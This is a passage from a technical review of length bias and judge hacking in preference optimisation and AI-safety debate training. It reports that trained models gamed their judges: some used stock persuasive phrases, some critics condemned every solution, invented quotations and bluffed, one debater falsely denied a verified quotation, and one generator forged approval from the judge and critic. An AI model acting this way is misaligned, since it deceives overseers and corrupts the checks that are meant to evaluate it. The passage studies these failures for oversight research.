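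The answer lengths reported for SimPO don't show severe truncation. Training shortened the average answer from 1,899 to 1,825 characters with the instruction-tuned Llama model and lengthened it from 1,571 to 1,833 with a Gemma model. Stopping early could still do more harm in a debate than in a chat, because the debater may leave the opponent's last claim unanswered.

Gupta and colleagues also designed a version that steers answers towards a fixed number of tokens. Average length converged on that number, but enforcing it too strictly lowered the win rate. A debate trainer could use this version to make both sides write about the same amount, which would remove most of the judge's length bias without any b-hat. But a debater with more evidence could not use more words to present it.

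### How the 2024 results have held up

There is stronger evidence that a length term controls length than that it improves quality. When Meng and colleagues retested length-regularised DPO, its length-controlled win rate differed from that of ordinary DPO by between −0.6 and +2.3 points, and its raw win rate was lower in three of the four settings.

Even the length-controlled gains need caution. Lamparth and colleagues, who later reanalysed length-regularised DPO, note that changing only the instructions about length moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. Every gain from the length term in the retest is smaller than that range. SimPO's gains over DPO, 3.8 to 6.4 points, are about as large as the range but harder to attribute to length, because the two methods' answers were similarly long.

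A length term also leaves errors unrelated to length. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that DPO and SimPO can both fail when the data contain few examples of some choices. In their example, a good choice appears often and a bad one rarely, but the bad one wins a comparison by chance. With at least about 10% probability, the trained policy then falls short of the best available one by more than 0.15 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Staying close to the starting model doesn't prevent this. Debaters face the same risk if a rare, misleading tactic happens to win the few debates where it appears.

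### Training on ties

A trainer can also change the preference data so that the policy learns to ignore length. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse how DPO learns to rely on a feature that doesn't affect quality. They describe two causes, which in a debate would be:

- Mean bias: winning speeches are longer on average, so the policy learns to favour length directly.
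- Leakage: longer speeches tend to contain more evidence, so some of the weight that belongs to evidence goes to length.

Both causes lie in the distribution of the data, so collecting more debates of the same kind doesn't help. Moya and colleagues instead add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in the irrelevant feature, and pick the winner of each tie at random. A policy that relies on length will confidently predict the winners of these ties and be wrong half the time. The loss therefore pushes the policy to rely less on length, while the ties don't directly affect its use of evidence.

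For a simplified linear policy, they derive a bound on how much of the irrelevant weight remains:

remaining share ≤ f · v / ( f · v + (1 − f) · v_tie )

Here f is the share of ordinary pairs, v is how much the irrelevant feature varies within them, and v_tie is how much it varies within ties. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and length varies five times as much within the ties, at most 37.5% of the weight remains. The two sides of a tie should therefore differ a lot in length.

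In their language-model experiment, the model chose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined quality, while features such as building age and lobby size only correlated with it. A model trained with ordinary DPO chose correctly 92% of the time on data like the training data, but only 64% of the time when the correlation was reversed. With ties, accuracy on the reversed data rose to 87%, and accuracy on data like the training data stayed at 92%. The gain is large, but relevant and irrelevant features are much easier to separate in a hotel listing than words and evidence are in a speech.

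*Selective Tie Learning*, an October 2026 follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues, tests which ties are worth including. The method picks the ties where the ordinary DPO policy most strongly favours one of the two equal answers. On the hotel task, 500 such ties gave 92.1% accuracy on reversed data, against 74.6% for 500 random ones. A second task is closer to style, because the better answer usually contained more emojis. On that task, 500 selected ties gave 68.4%, against 59.3% for random ones, so much of the reliance on emojis probably remained.

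*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) goes further and always labels the tie against the usual style bias, weighting ties so that the average style difference across the dataset is zero. In a debate, the shorter version would win every tie. This removes the mean bias at the start of training but not the leakage. It also depends on the bias in the ties matching that in the ordinary pairs. If the ties are too strong, the debater learns to be terse, as it does when b-hat is too high. Random labels are safer when the trainer doesn't know the size of the bias.

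For debate, the obvious ties are the pairs of original and restated speeches that could also be used to estimate b. If the trainer trained on these pairs, it wouldn't be necessary to calculate b-hat. But the two versions have to be equally good, and commenters on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the first paper, agree that ties cannot improve a model beyond the quality measure used to choose them.

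### A length charge in a debater's training target

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters with a modified form of DPO in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Each training pair contains two alternative speeches for the same side of the same debate. The reward for a speech is the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate. They estimated this by playing the debate out.

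Ordinary DPO would use only which speech had the higher reward. Arnesen and colleagues also use the size of the difference, by giving each pair a soft label between 0 and 1:

target = σ( γ · ( r₀ − r₁ ) )

Here r₀ and r₁ are the two rewards, and γ sets how much a difference in confidence counts. The policy's predicted preference is σ(s₀ − s₁), where s₀ and s₁ are the speeches' implicit rewards. The main part of the loss is the cross-entropy between the target and this prediction, which is lowest when they are equal.

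A trainer could add a length penalty to this method. No published experiment appears to have done so, and the following example and its numbers are invented.

Suppose γ is 7, a 260-word speech leaves the judge 70% confident, and a 180-word alternative leaves the judge 60% confident. The raw target is σ(7 × 0.10), or 0.67. If the trainer subtracts 0.10 from the confidence per 100 words, the rewards become 0.44 and 0.42, and the target falls to σ(7 × 0.02), or 0.53.

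With a β of 0.1, fitting the raw target would multiply the ratio of the longer speech's probability to the shorter one's by about 1,100, compared with the reference model. Fitting the adjusted target would multiply that ratio by only about 4.

The trainer can get the same optimum by leaving the target alone and adding a margin to the policy's side, as Park and colleagues do. The raw reward difference contributes 0.7 to the log-odds, and the charge for 80 extra words is 7 × 0.08 = 0.56. Writing s for s₀ − s₁:

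- Adjusted target: σ(s) = σ(0.7 − 0.56), so s = 0.14.
- Margin on the policy's side: σ(s + 0.56) = σ(0.7), so s = 0.14.

The two versions differ slightly before they reach the optimum. When s is zero, the first pushes the policy with a strength of 0.035 and the second with 0.032. A real network can't fit every pair exactly, so the two could produce slightly different debaters.

Soft labels also give the length term a more precise effect. With a win-or-loss label, the target is 1 and no finite s reaches it, so on a single pair the length term changes only the speed of learning. A soft label gives each pair a finite optimum, which the length term shifts. Having a finite optimum also limits how much the policy can learn from one lucky verdict, provided the judge was not very confident.

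A fixed penalty on confidence works less well in lopsided debates. The next table compares it with a correction to the judge's log-odds, using a b-hat of 0.4 and an opponent's response of 180 words.

| Judge's confidence after 260 and 180 words | Raw target | Fixed charge | Log-odds correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

In the second row, the fixed penalty reverses the preference and trains the debater to write the shorter speech, even though the longer one was better after an accurate correction for length. Correcting the log-odds avoids this. Converting the result back to a probability seems worthwhile because Arnesen and colleagues found that confidence worked slightly better as a reward than its log-odds.

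The correction should also cover the opponent's reply, since its length affects the judge's final confidence. The trainer could correct each played-out debate for the total difference in words, average the results for each speech, and then calculate the target.

Switching to SimPO's average log-probabilities would not replace the style adjustment, because the target of 0.67 would still contain the judge's bias. Soft labels can easily represent ties. The trainer can give a speech and its longer restatement a target of exactly 0.5 without having the judge read either version, which has the same effect on average as picking the winner at random.

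## Debaters trained on the raw verdict

Across several published runs, debaters trained on the raw verdict learned to pad their arguments, use stock phrases, quote more heavily and make unfounded criticisms. A length correction would affect each of these habits differently, which complicates the case for using one.

### Three training runs

In 2023, Anthropic trained debaters that started from Claude 2. As in Khan and colleagues' experiments, the questions came from QuALITY, only the debaters could read the passage, and a program verified quotations for the judge. Each debater wrote one argument for its assigned answer without seeing the other's, because in earlier attempts models had failed to engage with their opponents. The reward was:

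reward for A = judge's logit for A − judge's logit for B

A logit is the raw score a language model gives a possible next word before converting scores into probabilities. When only two words are possible, the difference between their logits is the judge's log-odds, so a trainer could have subtracted b-hat · d from this reward without converting it. B received the same reward with the opposite sign. Anthropic also added a score from a preference model, a kind of reward model. This score can add its own length bias, and it means the two debaters' rewards no longer add up to a constant. Later experiments gave similar results without the preference model score.

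Arnesen and colleagues used harder questions from the same dataset. Both debaters wrote their opening speeches at the same time, read them, and then each wrote a second and final speech. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on speeches by human and GPT-4 debaters, then trained it with soft-label DPO, using the judge's confidence in the debater's side as the reward. They measured progress from the fine-tuned model.

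A run published in July 2026 moved to competition mathematics and did not assign the debaters answers. One copy of the model proposed a solution, another copy criticised it, and the judge decided whether the solution was valid. In a longer version, the proposer replied and the critic had the last word. The critic gained whatever the proposer lost.

| | Anthropic | Arnesen and colleagues | Mathematics run |
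|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Claude 2 | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Claude 2, later trained alongside the debaters | GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model |
| Reward | Difference in logits | Judge's confidence | Judge's decision on the solution |
| Algorithm | PPO | Soft-label DPO | Policy gradient |
| Length limits | None on quotation | Prompt asks for concise speeches | 768 tokens per generation |

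Arnesen and colleagues probably had a hard length limit too. Their published example speeches break off mid-sentence, including those of a model with no debate training, which suggests that a token cap cut them short. Debaters whose speeches mostly reach a cap can't gain much by padding, but they can change how they use the available length.

### Stock phrases and a trained judge

Anthropic was ready to penalise quotation if debaters started copying large parts of the passage, but the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant. The run's author read about 30 debates without knowing which model had written them, and thought training had made the debaters better at finding evidence for their side.

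Early experiments with a fixed judge went less well. In a comment on the published results, the author recalled that the debater had picked up simple phrases that scored well with the judge. For example, when it argued for the wrong answer, it always began by granting that the right one might look correct at first glance. Such an opening takes about 20 words. With a b-hat of 0.4 per 100 words, a length correction would deduct only 0.08 from the log-odds, which would do little to discourage it.

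Anthropic's remedy was to train the judge in parallel with the debaters. The judge read the debaters' current arguments and learned to predict the correct answer. The comment gives no figures, but according to its author this made the stock phrases a non-issue. The method might work because a phrase that appears mainly in arguments for wrong answers helps a judge trained on the right answers to spot the liar.

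As a control, Anthropic trained a "blind" judge on the same questions without showing it the arguments. The table gives accuracy on 500 questions that neither judge had trained on.

| Training step | Judge that reads the debate | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge did not improve, so the first judge's 4.6-point gain came from reading debates better rather than guessing answers better. The gain did not clearly come from better debaters either, since Anthropic found no strong relation, for any given judge, between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy.

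Training the judge is an alternative to adjusting its verdict, since training can reduce the judge's bias directly. A judge that learns from correct answers should weight length only by how well it predicts the truth once content is taken into account. If honest and dishonest debaters pad equally, that weight is zero. If each extra 100 words multiplied the odds that a debater was lying by 1.5, the best weight would be about −0.4, and padding would reduce the debater's reward. The trainer doesn't have to estimate b or list the features to correct, which is a large advantage when debaters discover tricks that nobody expected.

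Training the judge this way requires known correct answers, but debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. The Anthropic author proposed a test of whether the training carries over: train the judge on tasks with known answers, freeze it, and continue to train the debaters on a new task. Once the judge is frozen, however, the debaters can again look for errors it never learned to avoid. Estimating b-hat from restated speeches doesn't require correct answers, so a trainer could keep measuring length bias on the new task after judge training has stopped.

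Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on the verdicts of human judges, about 10% of which were wrong. They wanted calibrated probabilities and a judge less inclined to agree with whoever was speaking. Before fine-tuning, the model had sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time. Training on human verdicts can fix both problems, but it also teaches the judge any preference for length that the humans had.

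### More quotation and more accurate judgments

Arnesen and colleagues' fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the starting model. Judge accuracy in self-play rose by 4 percentage points on 433 test questions, although the judge never trained on these debaters' speeches. The gain was statistically significant and appeared on both easy and hard questions. Judge accuracy showed no such trend with consultants, who had no opponent.

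A tactic that works equally well for true and false answers can't produce this result, because in self-play both sides use it. So at least part of what the debaters learned must have helped the honest side more.

Quotation is the most likely candidate. The trained debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the starting model's. The consultants quoted 70% less, though that trend was barely significant. The consultants also became repetitive. In their second speeches, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in the first, even though their prompt asked for new material.

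A length correction could easily penalize the debaters for quoting more. Suppose there had been no cap, and the starting model had written 200 words and the trained one 240, with quotations making up the extra 40. (These lengths are invented.) A win rate of 82.5% corresponds to log-odds of 1.55. If the judge's average log-odds in these matches were also 1.55, a regression on length alone would attribute all of it to the extra 40 words, giving a b-hat of 3.9 per 100 words. The correction would then cancel the trained debater's entire advantage.

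A trainer can avoid most of this confounding by giving each version of the debater its own strength term in the regression, as the leaderboards do for each chatbot. The strength terms would account for the difference between versions, and b-hat would depend on variation in length within each version. Some confounding would remain, because speeches with more quotations would still tend to be longer.

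Genuine quotations aren't always relevant evidence, though. In one of the published debates, about whether a man wanted to ask his girlfriend for a temporary or a permanent marriage, a trained debater closed both speeches with a long, genuine quotation about the man's fury at a broken elevator, which has no bearing on the question. A reward for verified quotations would have given it full credit. But the starting model in the same debate had filled much of its second speeches by repeating a few sentences until the speeches were cut off. In this example at least, training on the raw verdict replaced pure repetition with material from the story, some of it relevant.

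In the same debate, the trained debater falsely told the judge that its opponent's quotation was not in the text, although the program had verified it, and then repeated the quotation itself. One transcript can't show how common this was. The judge could have caught the lie by checking the marks around the quotation, but a correction for length would have subtracted almost nothing.

Arnesen and colleagues also found little sign that rebuttal mattered. Judgments were just as accurate when separately trained debaters gave one speech each as when debaters gave two. A trainer who wanted shorter debates could therefore have dropped the second speech in this setting without making judgments less accurate.

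The one-speech experiment also isolates the effect of having an opponent during training. The judge saw two consultants' speeches for opposite answers, in the same format as a one-speech debate. During the second half of training, judges were more accurate with every version of the debaters than with the consultants, and the difference was significant for all but the last version of the consultants. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported assertion looks weaker next to an opponent's well-supported speech. If so, training against an opponent already removes some of the reward for unsupported assertions.

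These results come from a task in which debaters can settle many questions by quoting a passage. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers pointed out that earlier DeepMind work had not found positive results for debate on closed-book tasks, such as difficult science questions, with a weaker model as the judge. Debaters have no passage to quote on such tasks and might offer something less useful instead.

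### A second judge as a test

Arnesen and colleagues also had an untrained GPT-4o judge the debates and consultations, to test whether the models had learned to exploit the judge that rewarded them in training. Across versions of the debaters, win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with only 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants had apparently learned to appeal to peculiarities of their training judge, while most of what the debaters learned worked on both judges.

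This test is easy to run and doesn't require known answers, but a high correlation doesn't rule out judge hacking. If three versions of a debater win 30%, 50% and 70% of the time with the training judge and 40%, 50% and 60% with the other judge, the correlation is perfect even though the improvement is only half as large with the other judge. A trainer should also report the size of the gain under each judge.

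Shared biases are a bigger problem, because padding works equally well on any two judges with the same b. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o come from the same developer and may well have the same b. To detect padding, the second judge should have a b close to zero. If a debater's gains shrink under that judge, length is a likely cause.

### Critics that learned to condemn everything

In the mathematics run, the proposer's solutions became more accurate during training. With the weaker Llama judge, debate did better than training the proposer on the judge's verdict alone, but worse than training it on the correct answers. With the stronger judge, the methods were hard to tell apart. These comparisons used only one random seed, and the researchers had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the version without a critic.

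Meanwhile, in the longer format, the weaker judge's agreement with the correct answers fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language, whether or not it had found an error. In some debates it first agreed that the solution looked right and turned against it only in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge showed the same trend, but more slowly.

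The solutions still improved. The learning algorithm compares several attempts at the same question, so it needs only a difference between the verdicts on good and bad solutions, and that difference can remain even when the critic is hostile. Suppose a judge gives correct solutions log-odds of 1 and wrong ones −1, so it accepts 73% and 27% of them, respectively. If harsh criticism lowers both log-odds by 2, the rates fall to 27% and 5%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but the gap in acceptance rates is still 22 percentage points, down from 46.

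A length correction would not have helped. Calling a proof inadequate takes no more words than calling it adequate, and the cap of 768 tokens already limited the length of a critique. The correction would also be hard to define, because d would compare the length of a solution with the length of a critique. These are different kinds of text, so a difference in their length is weak evidence of padding. A trainer would need a separate baseline for each role.

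The rules of the game cause this problem. The critic is rewarded only when the judge rejects the solution, even if the solution is correct, and the critic also speaks last. The researchers suggest penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer shows that a criticism is unfounded, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. Neither change requires measuring style. The researchers add that each fix may only uncover a subtler failure.

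### Selecting arguments without training

Arcadia Alignment studied the same proposer-and-critic game in 2026 without training any weights. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model then judged every combination. The researchers simulated training by shifting probability towards the texts that scored best.

If N solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (N), the chance that best-of-n selection picks the solution with rank k is:

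( k / N )ⁿ − ( (k − 1) / N )ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top-ranked solution's share rises from 2% to 18%. The ranking is reversed for the critic, whose goal is a low score from the judge. The researchers could therefore vary the pressure on each player separately, which is difficult in reinforcement learning.

The experiments used 28 questions from competitive programming, formal proofs and grid puzzles. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the win rate but lowered accuracy, a clear case of judge hacking. Adding a critic reversed this effect. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. Selecting the strongest critiques gave almost the same accuracy as using ordinary ones. In a follow-up, the benefit came mostly from averaging the judge's score over several critiques, except on programming questions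 with a rebuttal.

To check whether debate helped only because it used more text, the researchers gave the proposer extra room to think, equal to the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on formal proofs. This control doesn't measure b.

Two critiques of the same faulty program show how little length can matter next to content. The longer one worked through several small cases, wrongly concluded that the program got them right, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. The shorter one claimed to have found a counterexample and reduced the judge's confidence to zero. That counterexample was partly wrong, because it gave the correct answer as 4 when it is 5 (the program's answer was 6). The judge reached the right verdict by relying on a false number, an error that a correction for style would not have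 detected.

Extra words could also hurt the critic. The debaters had no private space to reason, so critics sometimes raised several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. The researchers report that the judge had become suspicious by then. In a setup like this, an estimate of b might be low or even negative because long critiques contain more retracted claims.

Best-of-N selection can only choose among texts the model already writes, separately for each question. It can't produce a habit that spreads across all questions, such as Anthropic's stock phrases or the indiscriminate criticism in the mathematics run. Its mild results with optimised critics are therefore weak evidence of what a longer training run would do.

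### Human judges and deliberate rhetoric

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They prompted language models to debate using particular kinds of rhetoric rather than training them, so the results show what sways people but not what debaters would learn by themselves.

One experiment used 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In 64 of them, one side used one of four kinds of rhetoric: steering by first impressions, fallacious reasoning, jargon or verbosity. That side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rhetoric moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

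Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, 11.1 points, but its interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3, so it is not statistically significant on its own. The study found no evidence that the four kinds differed in strength. The 11.1-point figure can't be used to estimate b for human judges, because the verbose speeches had an extra supporting reason as well as more words.

The average effect is probably larger than it would be for typical debates, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six language-model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. This filter is a reasonable way to look for a vulnerability, and it somewhat resembles the selection that training performs, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often such rhetoric works.

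Only 30% of the participants who read a manipulated debate correctly identified the manipulated side. These participants sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them. But they identified the side after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

Speaking order seems to have mattered even more. People were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, and the first two may simply have been easier.

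In debate training, this matters most when the judge is a model trained to imitate human verdicts. If people respond to verbosity and jargon, the model probably will too, and the debaters will then optimise against it thousands of times.

### Style, evidence and false claims

The behaviours that appeared during training fall into three groups, and only some of them are style.

| Learned behaviour | Run | Kind | Likely effect of a length correction |
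|---|---|---|---|
| Stock opening phrases | Anthropic, fixed judge | Style | Almost none |
| Repeating earlier quotations | Arnesen and colleagues, consultants | Style | Discourages it if length can vary |
| Quoting more of the story | Arnesen and colleagues, debaters | Mostly evidence | May punish it |
| Denying a genuine quotation | Arnesen and colleagues, one debate | False claim | Almost none |
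| Harsh, emotive tone | Mathematics run | Style | Almost none |
| Unfounded objections | Mathematics run | False claim | Almost none |

Repetition is the clearest target for a length correction, but only the consultants learned to repeat themselves. Quotation is the behaviour a correction is most likely to damage, and it probably helped the judge. Debaters could still learn to pad, since length caps limited their room to do so in at least one of the runs, and Arnesen and colleagues tracked quotation and repetition instead of total length.

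The critics' speeches combine a harsh tone with false claims, so a trainer would have to find out which one sways the judge before choosing a remedy. One way is to rewrite a harsh critique in neutral language with the same objections and show both versions to the judge. If the judge rejects a correct solution after the harsh version but accepts it after the neutral one, the tone caused the rejection, and an adjustment for emphasis could help. If the judge rejects the solution after both, the objections themselves are enough to mislead it, and removing the reward for tone would still leave the critic free to invent more plausible errors.

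## Debaters trained with a penalty on long critiques

In August 2026, Google DeepMind published the closest existing test of a length correction in debate training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, and penalised critiques that ran over a word limit. The judge stayed reliable for longer than in training without a critic, but the experiments don't show how much the penalty contributed.

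### The two roles and the reward

The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that received no training. The questions resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school contest in which every problem has a definite answer. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation questions on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run the judge was weaker than the policy it supervised.

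The policy plays both the generator, which writes a solution ending in a final answer, and the critic, which reads the solution and argues that the answer is wrong. It reasons privately before writing in either role, and the judge reads only the visible text. The judge votes on whether the final answer is correct, not on the quality of the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues sample eight votes for each debate. The generator's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r, so a six-to-two vote for the generator gives them 0.75 and 0.25.

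The critic's prompt sets a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and the trainer subtracts an amount proportional to any excess. If w is the number of visible words in the critique, L the limit and c the charge per word, then:

critic's reward = 1 − r − c · max(0, w − L)

The paper doesn't give the size of the penalty. The generator doesn't gain what the critic loses, so the game is no longer constant-sum once a critique exceeds the word limit. In a three-turn version, the generator also writes a rebuttal under the same kind of limit. The generator's first solution has no word limit in either version.

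At each training step, the system picks one turn of a debate at random, samples several versions of it and continues the debate from each version to a verdict. If two sampled critiques of the same solution win the same number of votes but only one exceeds the length limit, the shorter one receives a higher reward.

Kenton and colleagues compare debate with two other kinds of training run. In the baseline, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge votes on the solution alone. In the other, a program checks the final answer against the true one, which shows roughly how well the policy could do with a perfect judge.

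### Critiques without a limit

In preliminary runs without word limits, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost all prompts. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to verbosity bias in the judge. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that accuracy collapsed. Neither account gives figures for these runs.

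A critic that nearly always wins leaves the generator with little to learn from. Suppose each of the eight votes has a 5% chance of going to a correct solution and a 1% chance of going to a wrong one. About 66% of correct solutions and 92% of wrong ones would get no votes, so they would all earn the same reward of zero. Training doesn't always collapse as a result, since solutions kept improving under a hostile critic in the mathematics run of July 2026.

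A strong length bias could produce this kind of dominance. If b were 0.4 per 100 words at every length, 1,000 words of padding would add 4.0 to the critic's log-odds and raise its chance of winning an even debate from 50% to 98%. However, a longer critique has room for more objections, both real and invented. The preliminary runs did not hold content fixed, so they can't show how much of the critic's success came from length alone.

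### The Matthews correlation as a measure of judge hacking

To detect judge hacking, Kenton and colleagues compare the judge's decisions with the true answers and calculate the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[ (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) ]

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same counts for wrong solutions. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge, about 0 for one whose decisions are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the coefficient during training.

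An invented example with 100 solutions, 75 of them correct, shows why they prefer it to the judge's accuracy:

| Situation | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hacking | 65 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 85% | 0.63 |
| Generator fools the judge | 74 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 79% | 0.34 |
| Critic fools the judge | 30 of 75 | 1 of 25 | 54% | 0.34 |

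In the second row, the judge accepts four fifths of the wrong solutions. Its accuracy falls by only six points because most solutions are correct, but its MCC falls by almost half. The MCC falls just as far in the third row, where the critic has persuaded the judge to reject correct solutions. The MCC alone can therefore reveal hacking by either player.

The MCC also depends slightly on how many solutions are correct. For a judge that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, it drops from 0.70 to 0.68 as the policy's accuracy rises from 50% to 75%. As the policy improves, its remaining mistakes may also become subtler, which could lower the MCC even if the policy had learned nothing about persuasion. This second effect is harder to rule out. Computing the MCC also requires known answers.

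### Accuracy with a limited critic

In the baseline, the generator's reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily, and accuracy peaked and then declined. When the critic had a word limit, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, critic with a word limit | 4 | 74.7% |
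| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate gained 2.1 points over the baseline and true answers gained 4.7, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap, although that percentage depends on a single run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same question as independent.

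They consider the stability more important than the two points. Without known answers, a trainer can't see when accuracy has peaked, so a method that holds its peak is safer than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

The baseline generator learned obvious hacks, inserting comments in the voice of the judge or of a critic who approved of the solution. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. In one published example, the generator gives the wrong answer, 128, to a puzzle about a secretary's pile of letters. It then adds invented approval from the critic and the judge, along with remarks about how easily it will win. The real judge accepted the solution. Most of that text is padding, but the dangerous part is the forged approval, which could fit into one sentence.

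Kenton and colleagues also tried a length rule with no opponent. They told the generator to write numbered steps, each within a character limit, and penalised violations. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then declined faster. They speculate that the format left the generator less capacity for the mathematics, so the experiment tests a rigid format as much as a length limit.

Matches between generators and critics from nearby points in training tested whether the debaters were still learning, which self-play win rates can't show. With a 100-word limit, the critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the generator for roughly the first 40%. Win rates then stayed fairly stable, with no clear sign that the two players were cycling through the same strategies.

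### Emphasis and bluffing within the limit

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. Later it rarely did, even though its default prompt described it as an "Honest Broker" with a duty to confirm correct solutions. A prompt telling it to argue against every solution led to the same behaviour. With both prompts, the critic learned to point out steps the generator had skipped and to quibble over the wording of the problem. The judge found the criticisms about skipped steps convincing, but the quibbles seldom won a majority of the votes.

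With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and used bold type and emphatic language. It occasionally dominated the game, but the generator's accuracy remained stable. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques in which the critic used capital letters and insisted that the judge had to reject the solution because of a catastrophic flaw. They regard this as judge hacking.

The evidence for bias substitution is mixed. If the limit were pushing the critic from length into emphasis, the tightest limit should produce the most emphasis, but Kenton and colleagues report stronger emphasis at the loosest limit. Longer critiques may simply contain more of everything, including bold type. Counting emphatic phrases at each limit, and in a run with no limit, would help decide between these explanations.

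The critic behaved worse in front of a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and keeping its replies under 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. This judge was easily swayed, and the critic relied mostly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and wrote in bold and capitals. Almost all of its valid objections were about copying errors.

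Adding a rebuttal from the generator helped. The judge's MCC was most stable and solution accuracy was highest in three-turn debates, followed by two-turn debates and then by the setup without a critic. Three-turn debates with the weakened judge came close to the accuracy of two-turn debates with the ordinary judge. But the extra turn did not make the debates more sober, since the generator's rebuttals also used capitals and accused the critic of misconduct.

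Brown-Cohen and Kenton would tolerate some of this. They plan to keep only the generator's first solution when the model is deployed, and they compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, a bluff matters only if it changes what the generator learns. They still list hacking in the later turns among the main problems to solve.

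### Errors that take longer to explain

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their own remedy, a word limit, can stop the critic from explaining a subtle error in depth when that would help the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the judge might then miss flaws in the solution.

Critics can explain some real errors well within a word limit. In one published debate with a 100-word limit, the generator found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a certain boundary value could occur. The critic explained in about 70 words that it could not, because the relevant equation has only one real root at that value and the problem requires three positive ones. The judge agreed and rejected the solution. In another debate, the critic used about 80 words to accuse a correct solution of contradicting itself. The judge checked the algebra and accepted the solution. A 100-word limit penalizes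 neither critique, so the judge has to tell them apart.

Other errors take more words to explain, for instance when the critic has to work through several cases. Suppose the limit is 100 words and the penalty is 0.002 for each word over it. Writing 150 words lowers the critic's reward by 0.1, while each of the judge's eight votes adds 0.125. The extra 50 words therefore help the critic only if they win about one more vote than its best 100-word version would. If that version would already win seven votes, the longer one could raise the reward by at most 0.025.

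The generator may also adapt to the limit. Its solutions have no length limit, so it could gain from mistakes that take more than 100 words to explain, or from arguments too tangled to summarise. Kenton and colleagues report no test for this. One could check this by giving a critic with no word limit the wrong solutions from early and late in training, and comparing how many words it needs to refute them.

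### How much of the result comes from the penalty

The preliminary runs suggest that some limit on critique length was necessary. But the main results don't include a run with no limit and otherwise identical settings, so the penalty's own effect is unknown.

The limit also combined an instruction in the prompt with a deduction from the reward. The instruction may have caused most of the effect, and the deduction may only have kept the critic following it. Separating their effects would take three runs with the same learning rate and otherwise identical prompts: one with no limit, one with only the instruction, and one with both.

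The published figures combine four debate runs: one each for limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and one with a different critic prompt. Kenton and colleagues checked that the different limits led to similar training dynamics and peak accuracy, and that the debate runs varied about as much as the three baseline runs. This suggests the exact limit doesn't matter much within that range, but with one run per limit, only a large difference would have been detectable.

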